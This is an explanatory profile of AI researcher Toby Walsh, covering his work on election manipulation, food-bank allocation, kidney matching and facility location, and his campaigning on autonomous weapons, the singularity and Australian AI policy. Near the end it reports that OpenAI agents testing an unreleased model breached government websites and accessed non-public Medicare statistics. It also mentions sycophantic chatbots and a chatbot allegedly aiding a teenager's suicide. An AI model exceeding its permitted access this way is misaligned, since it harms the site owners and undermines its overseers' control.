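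Walsh generated 10,000 random elections for each setting. If m is the size of the coalition and n the number of other voters, the chance that the coalition could get its way was close to

1 − ⅔ × e^(−m/√n)

With 100 other voters, a coalition of 10 succeeds about 75% of the time. With 10,000 others, a coalition of 100 is needed for the same success rate. Theorists had left open what happens when the coalition is about this size, just large enough to matter. In satisfiability, typical problems are hardest at such a borderline, but here the solver settled every election in a few branches. Walsh's explanation was that random votes usually spread the candidates so far apart that, by the time a coalition is large enough to change the result, the answer is obvious. He supported this with a rough calculation, not a proof, in which hard cases become exponentially rare as the election grows.

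He could produce hard elections only by designing them to be hard. In his "hung" election, all the other voters veto the coalition's favourite, and the coalition has exactly twice their weight, so it must split its vetoes into two equal halves. Adding one voter who voted at random and had about the same weight as a coalition member made the problem easy again.

The single transferable vote (STV) was a tougher test. Voters rank all the candidates. If nobody has a majority of first places, the candidate with the fewest drops out, each of those ballots passes to the voter's next choice, and the count repeats until someone has a majority. Australia elects its House of Representatives this way. In *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) called STV the only commonly used rule that is NP-hard to manipulate when all votes count equally.

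Walsh first improved the best existing algorithm, cutting the average time to find a manipulation, or to prove that there was none, from almost two hours to three minutes with 128 candidates and 128 voters. He then ran 1,000 elections per setting, with up to 128 candidates and 128 voters. The theoretical bound on the search grows like 1.62ᵐ, where m is the number of candidates, and exceeds 10²⁶ for 128 candidates. The search he observed grew like 1.008ᵐ, but this rate makes the result look a little better than it is because it applies when the number of voters is fixed. When Walsh doubled both candidates and voters from 64 to 128, the average search grew from 963 steps to about 159,000, or roughly 8% per added candidate. That is still far below the bound, and in elections of this size a single voter rarely had any chance of changing the result.

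He got similar results with correlated votes and with votes sampled from two real decisions. In one, ten teams of scientists ranked 32 possible trajectories for a NASA Mariner spacecraft, and in the other, a University of California committee was hiring a lecturer. Almost all of the millions of elections were easy.

NP-hardness is therefore a weak safeguard for an election. Walsh's experiments assume that the manipulator knows exactly how everybody else has voted. In real elections, not knowing the other ballots is probably a better protection than the difficulty of the computation. Manipulation by coalitions under STV also remains partly unexplored. *Manipulability of Single Transferable Vote* (Walsh, 2009), an earlier version of the study, left it as an open question, and in 2010 Walsh tested only coalitions whose members all cast the same vote.

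### Sharing food as it arrives

UNSW's profile of Walsh gives his background as mostly optimisation and mechanism design, the design of rules under which self-interested people behave as the designer intends. One mechanism design problem he studied came from Foodbank Australia, which passes donated food on to charities. Classical fair division assumes that all the goods are available at the start. Walsh (2014) pointed out in *Allocation in Practice* that a food bank must give food away during the day without knowing what will arrive later. The food bank also repeats the task every day, and the charities differ in how many people they can feed.

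Aleksandrov, Aziz and colleagues (2015), in *Online Fair Division*, studied two simple rules for allocating items to charities as they arrive. Each charity declares whether it likes the item. LIKE gives the item to one of the charities that like it, chosen at random. BALANCED LIKE also chooses at random, but only among the charities that like the item and, of these, have received the fewest items so far.

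Suppose that two charities like both of two items, and the first charity values them at 1 and 3. If it is honest under BALANCED LIKE, it gets one item or the other with equal probability, worth 2 on average. But if it hides its liking for the first item, the other charity gets that item and the first charity is then certain of the one it values at 3. LIKE removes the temptation, but creates another problem:

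| | LIKE | BALANCED LIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value if the first charity is honest | 2 | 2 |
| Expected value if it hides its liking for the first item | 1.5 | 3 |
| Chance that one charity gets both items, if both are honest | 1/2 | 0 |

Aleksandrov and colleagues proved that LIKE is strategy-proof, meaning that no charity gains by lying. BALANCED LIKE is strategy-proof only when there are two charities and both value every item at either 0 or 1. It already fails with three charities. Suppose items a, b and c arrive in that order. The first charity wants all three, the second wants a and c, and the third wants only b. By pretending not to want a, the first charity raises its expected number of items from 9/8 to 5/4, while the third charity's chance of getting b falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

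A charity can gain by lying only if it knows what food is coming. A cautious charity would take the food it can get now, as Aleksandrov and colleagues noted, so honest bidding is more likely in practice than the theorem suggests. Lying also isn't always harmful. In the two-charity case, the other charity loses nothing if it values both items equally.

BALANCED LIKE has a further weakness when items differ greatly in value. Suppose one charity values the first item at 1 and the second at 9, and another wants only the second. The first charity honestly accepts the first item, so BALANCED LIKE gives the second to the other charity. Under LIKE, the first charity would also have had an even chance of getting the second item. But LIKE can leave a charity with nothing after a run of bad luck, and the people it serves would go unfed that night.

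In experiments with two to five charities and two to ten items, BALANCED LIKE did better for the worst-off charity, whether or not the charities were honest. Aleksandrov and colleagues suggested using BALANCED LIKE if the food can be packed into parcels of similar value, and LIKE otherwise. This advice is sensible because food banks can often choose how to pack their food.

The group's collection and delivery app, which planned routes for the food bank's trucks, went into use. The allocation rules had yet to be tested in the field in 2015, and any later use is unconfirmed. Other researchers have kept working on the theory, and *Online Fair Division: Pushing the Frontier of Approximate Proportionality* (2026) cites the food bank paper.

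### Matching kidneys to patients

Kidneys from dead donors pose a similar problem, because surgeons must transplant each one soon after it arrives. In *Deceased Organ Matching in Australia*, Walsh (2017) explained why age had become important. As roads got safer, fewer young people died on them, and the average age of donated organs rose from 32 in 1989 to 46 in 2014. Australia's system took no explicit account of age. An old patient might die with a young kidney that could have worked for decades in someone else. An old kidney would soon fail in a young patient, whose immune system would then make another match harder to find.

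Mattei, Saffidine and Walsh (2018) wrote in *Fairness in Deceased Organ Matching* that the existing "first come, first served" system for allocating kidneys was under review. The national Organ and Tissue Authority wanted to score kidneys from 0 to 100 by their risk of failure, and patients from 0 to 100 by how long they were likely to benefit. Walsh sought a rule that would give each arriving kidney to a patient with as close a score as possible, while remaining fair.

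Australia changed its kidney allocation system on 4 May 2021. The new algorithm introduced "survival matching" to get the most benefit from each kidney, according to *Changes to Australian Deceased Donor Kidney Allocation* (2021), a notice from the Transplantation Society of Australia and New Zealand (TSANZ). This resembles Walsh's goal, but TSANZ credits the work to its Renal Transplant Advisory Committee and a kidney allocation working group, and any contribution from him is unconfirmed. The algorithm was still in use in July 2025, according to OrganMatch's *Principles of the Kidney Matching Algorithms* (2025). DonateLife's *What's new in OrganMatch* mentions plans for a successor called KOALA.

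### Placing a facility fairly

Walsh has recently worked on facility location, where a group has to agree on one point along a line and everyone wants it as close as possible to their own position. The point could be the site of a water treatment plant on a river, the temperature of a classroom or the deadline for a project. In *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location*, Walsh (2025) asked whether a strategy-proof rule can make people nearly equally happy. He used a line from 0 to 1 and measured a person's happiness as 1 minus their distance from the facility. He measured inequality by the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone is equally happy.

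He first proved that no strategy-proof rule can guarantee an index within any fixed multiple of the lowest possible. If two people are at 0 and 1/2, only a facility at 1/4 gives perfect equality, which makes the lowest possible index 0. Every multiple of 0 is also 0, so the rule has to choose 1/4. If the two people are at 0 and 1, it has to choose 1/2 for the same reason. The person at 1/2 can therefore move the facility to their own location by claiming to be at 1.

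Walsh therefore switched to maximising 1 minus the Gini index, which allows a rule to be slightly unequal. A rule called MIDORNEAREST does well on this measure. It puts the facility at 1/2 if there are people on both sides, and otherwise at the position of the person nearest to 1/2. For the pair at 0 and 1/2, it chooses 1/2, so their happiness is 1/2 and 1. This gives a Gini index of 1/6 and a score of 5/6, against a best possible score of 1. Walsh proved that the ratio between the best score and the rule's score never exceeds the 6/5 in this example. No other strategy-proof rule can guarantee a better ratio if it makes no random choices, treats everyone alike and never passes over a point that would suit someone better and nobody worse.

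## How did he become a public voice on AI, and what does he argue?

Walsh was known mainly to other researchers until July 2015, when he became a public figure by helping to launch an open letter against autonomous weapons. Since then he has written six popular books and advised the Australian government, which he has more recently criticised for ignoring his advice.

### The campaign against autonomous weapons

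The letter came out on 28 July 2015, at the opening of IJCAI in Buenos Aires. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published it and eventually collected more than 20,000 signatures. Walsh was one of several organisers, and the signatories included Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". It excluded cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because a person chooses their targets. It warned mainly of an arms race. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous ones need no rare materials, so they would become cheap, and terrorists and dictators would soon get hold of them.

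Walsh organised the next two letters himself. In August 2017, when IJCAI met in Melbourne, he released one from 116 founders of robotics and AI companies, including Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. Newspapers reported it as a call for a ban, but the signatories only implored governments at the UN to find a way to protect everyone from autonomous weapons. That November, more than 100 AI researchers in Australia wrote to the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, asking him to support a ban, but his government did not.

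A boycott that Walsh organized in April 2018 had a quicker effect. More than 50 researchers said they would stop working with KAIST, a leading South Korean university that had opened a laboratory with an arms company. Within days, KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons, and the researchers called off the boycott.

Walsh has also spoken about these weapons at the UN in New York and Geneva. In 2022 Russia banned him from the country indefinitely, which his biographies attribute to his campaigning.

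Walsh gives both moral and practical reasons for banning autonomous weapons. He argues that a machine should never decide who lives and who dies, because it has no ethics and nobody can hold it to account. Software also still struggles to tell a soldier from a civilian, or to judge whether an attack would do too much harm to bystanders. He calls these weapons a new kind of weapon of mass destruction, because one programmer could do what used to take an army, without needing soldiers who might refuse an order.

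Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has long argued the opposite. He says that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger or exhaustion, and that a robot that feels none of these might obey the laws of war better. In the magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, the journalist Evan Ackerman used a similar argument against the 2015 letter, and added that no letter or treaty could keep such cheap technology from spreading. Walsh replied in the same magazine with Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, two other supporters of the letter. They argued that if trained soldiers break the rules so often that robots would do better, nobody can expect dictators and terrorists to program their robots to obey those rules.

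This is a stronger reply to Arkin than to Ackerman. On enforcement, Walsh points to earlier treaties, such as the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which stigmatised a weapon without abolishing the technology behind it. But inspectors can look for a laser, whereas a remotely piloted drone may need only new software to choose its own targets, and campaigners have not yet shown how anyone would check for that.

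The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the laser ban. Governments began discussing autonomous weapons there in 2014, and a formal expert group first met in November 2017. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. The General Assembly, which votes by majority, backed further talks in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with Russia voting against. The expert group had until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to finish its work. No binding treaty on autonomous weapons exists, and it is unconfirmed whether the conference decided to negotiate one.

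UNSW's *AI Insider* (2025) reports that Walsh has also joined a global commission on the responsible use of AI by armed forces and attended a meeting in The Hague as a member.

### The singularity paper

Hawking and Musk had also warned that AI might escape human control, but Walsh was more sceptical of this. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design an even better one, which would start an "intelligence explosion". In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude.

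He doubted the runaway growth but still expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 or 40 years, between 2046 and 2056. "I am not predicting that AI will fail to achieve super-human intelligence," he wrote. He thought people might have to program much of that intelligence themselves, painfully.

A year later Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, answered him point by point. Yampolskiy (2017) noted in *The Singularity May Be Near* that he had made nearly the same arguments in 2015, but he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did. He thanked Walsh for encouraging the reply.

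| Argument | Walsh | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-thinking dog | Speed alone does not bring intelligence. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. | With thousands of years of training, a dog might learn to play decently. Until someone simulates one, the argument is speculation. |
| Anthropocentric | Human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum, and there is no reason why passing it should set off runaway growth. | It may be special after all. With unlimited time and memory, a person could compute anything that a general-purpose computer can. |
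| Meta-intelligence | Being good at a task is different from being able to improve one's ability to do it. | A superintelligent machine would by definition also be better than people at AI research. |
| Diminishing returns | Early improvements are easy and later ones hard, so even endless improvement might lead only to a limited total. | Some shrinking gains add up without limit, and a better system may find better improvements. |
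| Limits of intelligence | Physics limits any thinking machine, and other limits may emerge from the complexity of intelligence itself. They need not be far above the human level. | The limits may be so distant that growth would look like an explosion to us anyway. |
| Computational complexity | Some problems grow harder faster than any exponential improvement in computers, and others no program can solve at all. | A machine can be superintelligent without solving those, and there are plenty of solvable problems left. |

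The last argument draws on Walsh's own field, but it is less convincing given his election experiments, in which an NP-hard problem was nearly always easy to solve. Walsh concedes in the paper that programs can often handle such problems in practice, but adds that some are hard to solve even approximately.

On diminishing returns the two men chose different sums. Walsh imagined that each improvement is half the size of the one before, in which case a system never more than doubles its intelligence. Yampolskiy answered with the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, which grows past any number. It does so extremely slowly, however. The table compares both with a system that improves by 10% every time, starting in each case from an intelligence of 1:

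| Gains | After 10 improvements | After 100 improvements |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … | just under 2 | just under 2 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … | 3.0 | 5.2 |
| 10% of the current level | 2.6 | about 13,800 |

Yampolskiy's series needs more than 12,000 improvements to reach 10. It disproves the claim that shrinking gains must hit a ceiling, but it grows too slowly to be called an explosion. An explosion requires gains that keep pace with the level already reached. The philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next system. Neither paper shows whether the thesis is true.

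Walsh considered the meta-intelligence argument one of his strongest, and Yampolskiy thought it was probably the strongest of the six. The evidence in 2016 supported Walsh. Programs had become much better at recognising speech and images, but this had not improved their learning algorithms, which people still designed by hand. He compared the programs with humans, who find it far easier to improve at one task than to improve at learning itself.

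Later evidence has weakened this argument. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks. Improving a learning algorithm is largely work of this kind. METR also measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. That length rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up to 27 hours by November 2026, and METR put the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

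That is exponential growth, but it falls short of a singularity in Walsh's sense. Companies have been adding computing power, data and staff all along, so the trend does not show that machines alone are driving it. Walsh had also pointed out that exponential growth depends on the scale, since a quantity that keeps doubling rises in a straight line on a logarithmic one. That same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI may automate AI research without this leading to superintelligence. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones.

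His forecast of 30 or 40 years now looks too cautious. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Ege Erdil, one of the more sceptical researchers, gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

### Red flags and advice to government

Walsh made a more modest proposal in "Turing's Red Flag", a 2016 article in *Communications of the ACM*. The title refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person, and to a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk in front of a motor vehicle, carrying a red flag. Walsh wanted a law to stop machines from passing for people outside the laboratory. Designers would have to make an autonomous system hard to mistake for anything else, and it would have to identify itself at the start of any interaction. A driverless car, for example,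 would look different from other cars so that people nearby knew what to expect from it.

Such a law does little against fraudsters, who would ignore it, but it is easy for honest companies to obey. Since 2019, California has required some bots to disclose that they are bots if they are trying to sell something or influence a vote. The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes a broader duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Walsh's influence on either law is unconfirmed.

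Walsh and the philosopher Neil Levy co-chaired a working group of the Australian Council of Learned Academies. Its 2019 report, *The Effective and Ethical Development of Artificial Intelligence*, recommended a national strategy and an independently led body to bring together government, industry, researchers and the public. Walsh later sat on a temporary group of 12 experts that advised the federal government on AI.

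The government planned to replace this group with a permanent advisory board, but dropped the idea in August 2025. By then it had spent A$188,000 choosing 12 nominees from 275 applicants, according to ACS, the professional body for Australian computing. The government also gave up its plans for dedicated AI laws, preferring to rely on existing ones. In late 2025 it announced a A$30 million AI Safety Institute inside the industry department. Walsh welcomed the institute but couldn't see why ministers would turn down independent advice they were getting free and in private.

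### The Press Club address

He took the complaint to the National Press Club in Canberra on 25 February 2026. He said that the government had ignored "almost all" of his advice, and that he and his colleagues would now give it in public, which would be more uncomfortable for ministers than for him. UNSW's *‘Dangerously unprepared’* (2026) quotes his central question, which was what made Australia so special that it would get the benefits of AI without the new laws other nations were introducing.

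His best evidence was that existing law had already failed once, when Parliament needed a new law to criminalise distributing deepfake nudes. He expected other new harms to need new laws too. The comparison with other nations was weaker, because the United States had no comprehensive federal AI law and the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone some of the main duties in the EU's AI Act.

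Much of the speech was about the companies. Citing Meta's internal documents, Walsh said that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had made 10% of its 2024 revenue, over US$16 billion, from scam advertisements and banned goods. He said that if a tenth of the goods in an Australian electronics chain were fake or illegal, people would want the shops shut by the weekend. He also said that training AI models on copyrighted books, including his own, was theft.

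Walsh was angriest about the case of Adam Raine, an American 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave him information on suicide methods and helped him plan his death. Walsh hoped they would win. He said chatbots are "designed to be sycophantic" because companies earn more when people keep talking to them. He also said people in Australia had written to him about chatbots that confirmed their wild theories.

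In the address, which UNSW had announced under the title "AI: doom or boom?", Walsh also asked for more funding. He said Canada had invested about six times as much in AI as Australia over five years, and Singapore fifteen times as much with less than a quarter of the population. He wanted Australia to double its spending on all research and development, then 1.68% of GDP, to catch up with other rich countries. Doubling it would take Australia well past their average of about 2.7%.

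He and the government agreed more on this point than the speech suggested. The day before, the assistant technology minister, Andrew Charlton, had told economists that Australia should build its own AI and not "lease someone else's brainpower".

Walsh also told politicians that regulating AI would win votes. In an August 2026 survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity. That fits his claim but doesn't show that anyone would change their vote over it.

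### The row over the OpenAI hearing

In September 2026 the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that AI agents from OpenAI had breached several Australian government websites in June, during testing of an unreleased model. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that the model accessed non-public statistics of Medicare, the national health insurance system, on 18 June, and that OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September by emailing a publicly listed address. The company said no personal health records had been accessed.

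OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to parliament's joint committee on AI in Sydney on 6 October. The chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. Kwon said OpenAI would report breaches immediately in future and would support a legal duty to do so.

In *The Guardian* the next day, Walsh wrote that it was "disappointing that the committee didn't lob a few harder questions". Pearlman's account partly supports this view. Near the end, Andrew Hastie, an opposition MP, invited Kwon to make a 60-second "elevator pitch" for AI and for working with its biggest companies. *AI Select Committee*, an opinion piece published in The Point on 14 October, also raised the question of whether the inquiry was scrutiny or a corporate sales pitch.

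When Walsh appeared before the committee on 21 October, its deputy chair, Senator Jonathon Duniam, demanded to know why he had not sent it the tough questions beforehand. *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026) describes the exchange as bickering. Duniam had a practical point, since the questions would have been more useful before the hearing, but the committee is responsible for preparing for its own witnesses.

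### *God AI* and the risk of extinction

Walsh's popular books are *It's Alive!* (2017), *2062* (2018), *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022), *Faking It* (2023), *The Shortest History of AI* (2025) and *God AI* (2026). *God AI*, published in Australia in September and in an American edition on 1 December, is about superintelligence. It has chapters on the singularity, extinction and limits. Limits were also a theme of the 2016 paper. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley, Walsh sees both catastrophe and great benefit as "very real possibilities".

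One danger in the book is a badly specified goal. King Midas asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an excerpt that Live Science published on 5 December, applies the story to an advanced AI that will do anything to carry out a poorly thought-out instruction. This could end in disaster even if the AI has no malice and doesn't improve itself at runaway speed, so Walsh can take the danger seriously and still doubt the singularity.

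The reviewer for The Point (2026) thought the book explains why people are "rightly concerned" that AI could wipe out humanity. The trade magazine Books+Publishing, quoted on the bookseller Harry Hartog's *God AI* page, found the book's conclusion that AI will reflect humanity's values and flaws both reassuring and disturbing.

Walsh has become more alarmed about AI since 2016, at least about what companies do with it. In his paper that year, he wrote that without a singularity, AI's impact "may be less dramatic than either the pessimists or the optimists have predicted". At the Press Club ten years later, he said, "We're about to supercharge the sort of harms we saw with social media". He added that his greatest fear was having to come back in three or four years and say "We tried to warn you" after another generation of young Australians had been sacrificed for the profits of Big Tech.

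These fears are about chatbots, scams and weak laws. It is much less clear whether he also thinks extinction is more likely than he did in 2016. He has now written a book that treats extinction as a serious possibility, but in the 2016 paper he gave no probability for it and never claimed that superhuman machines would be safe.
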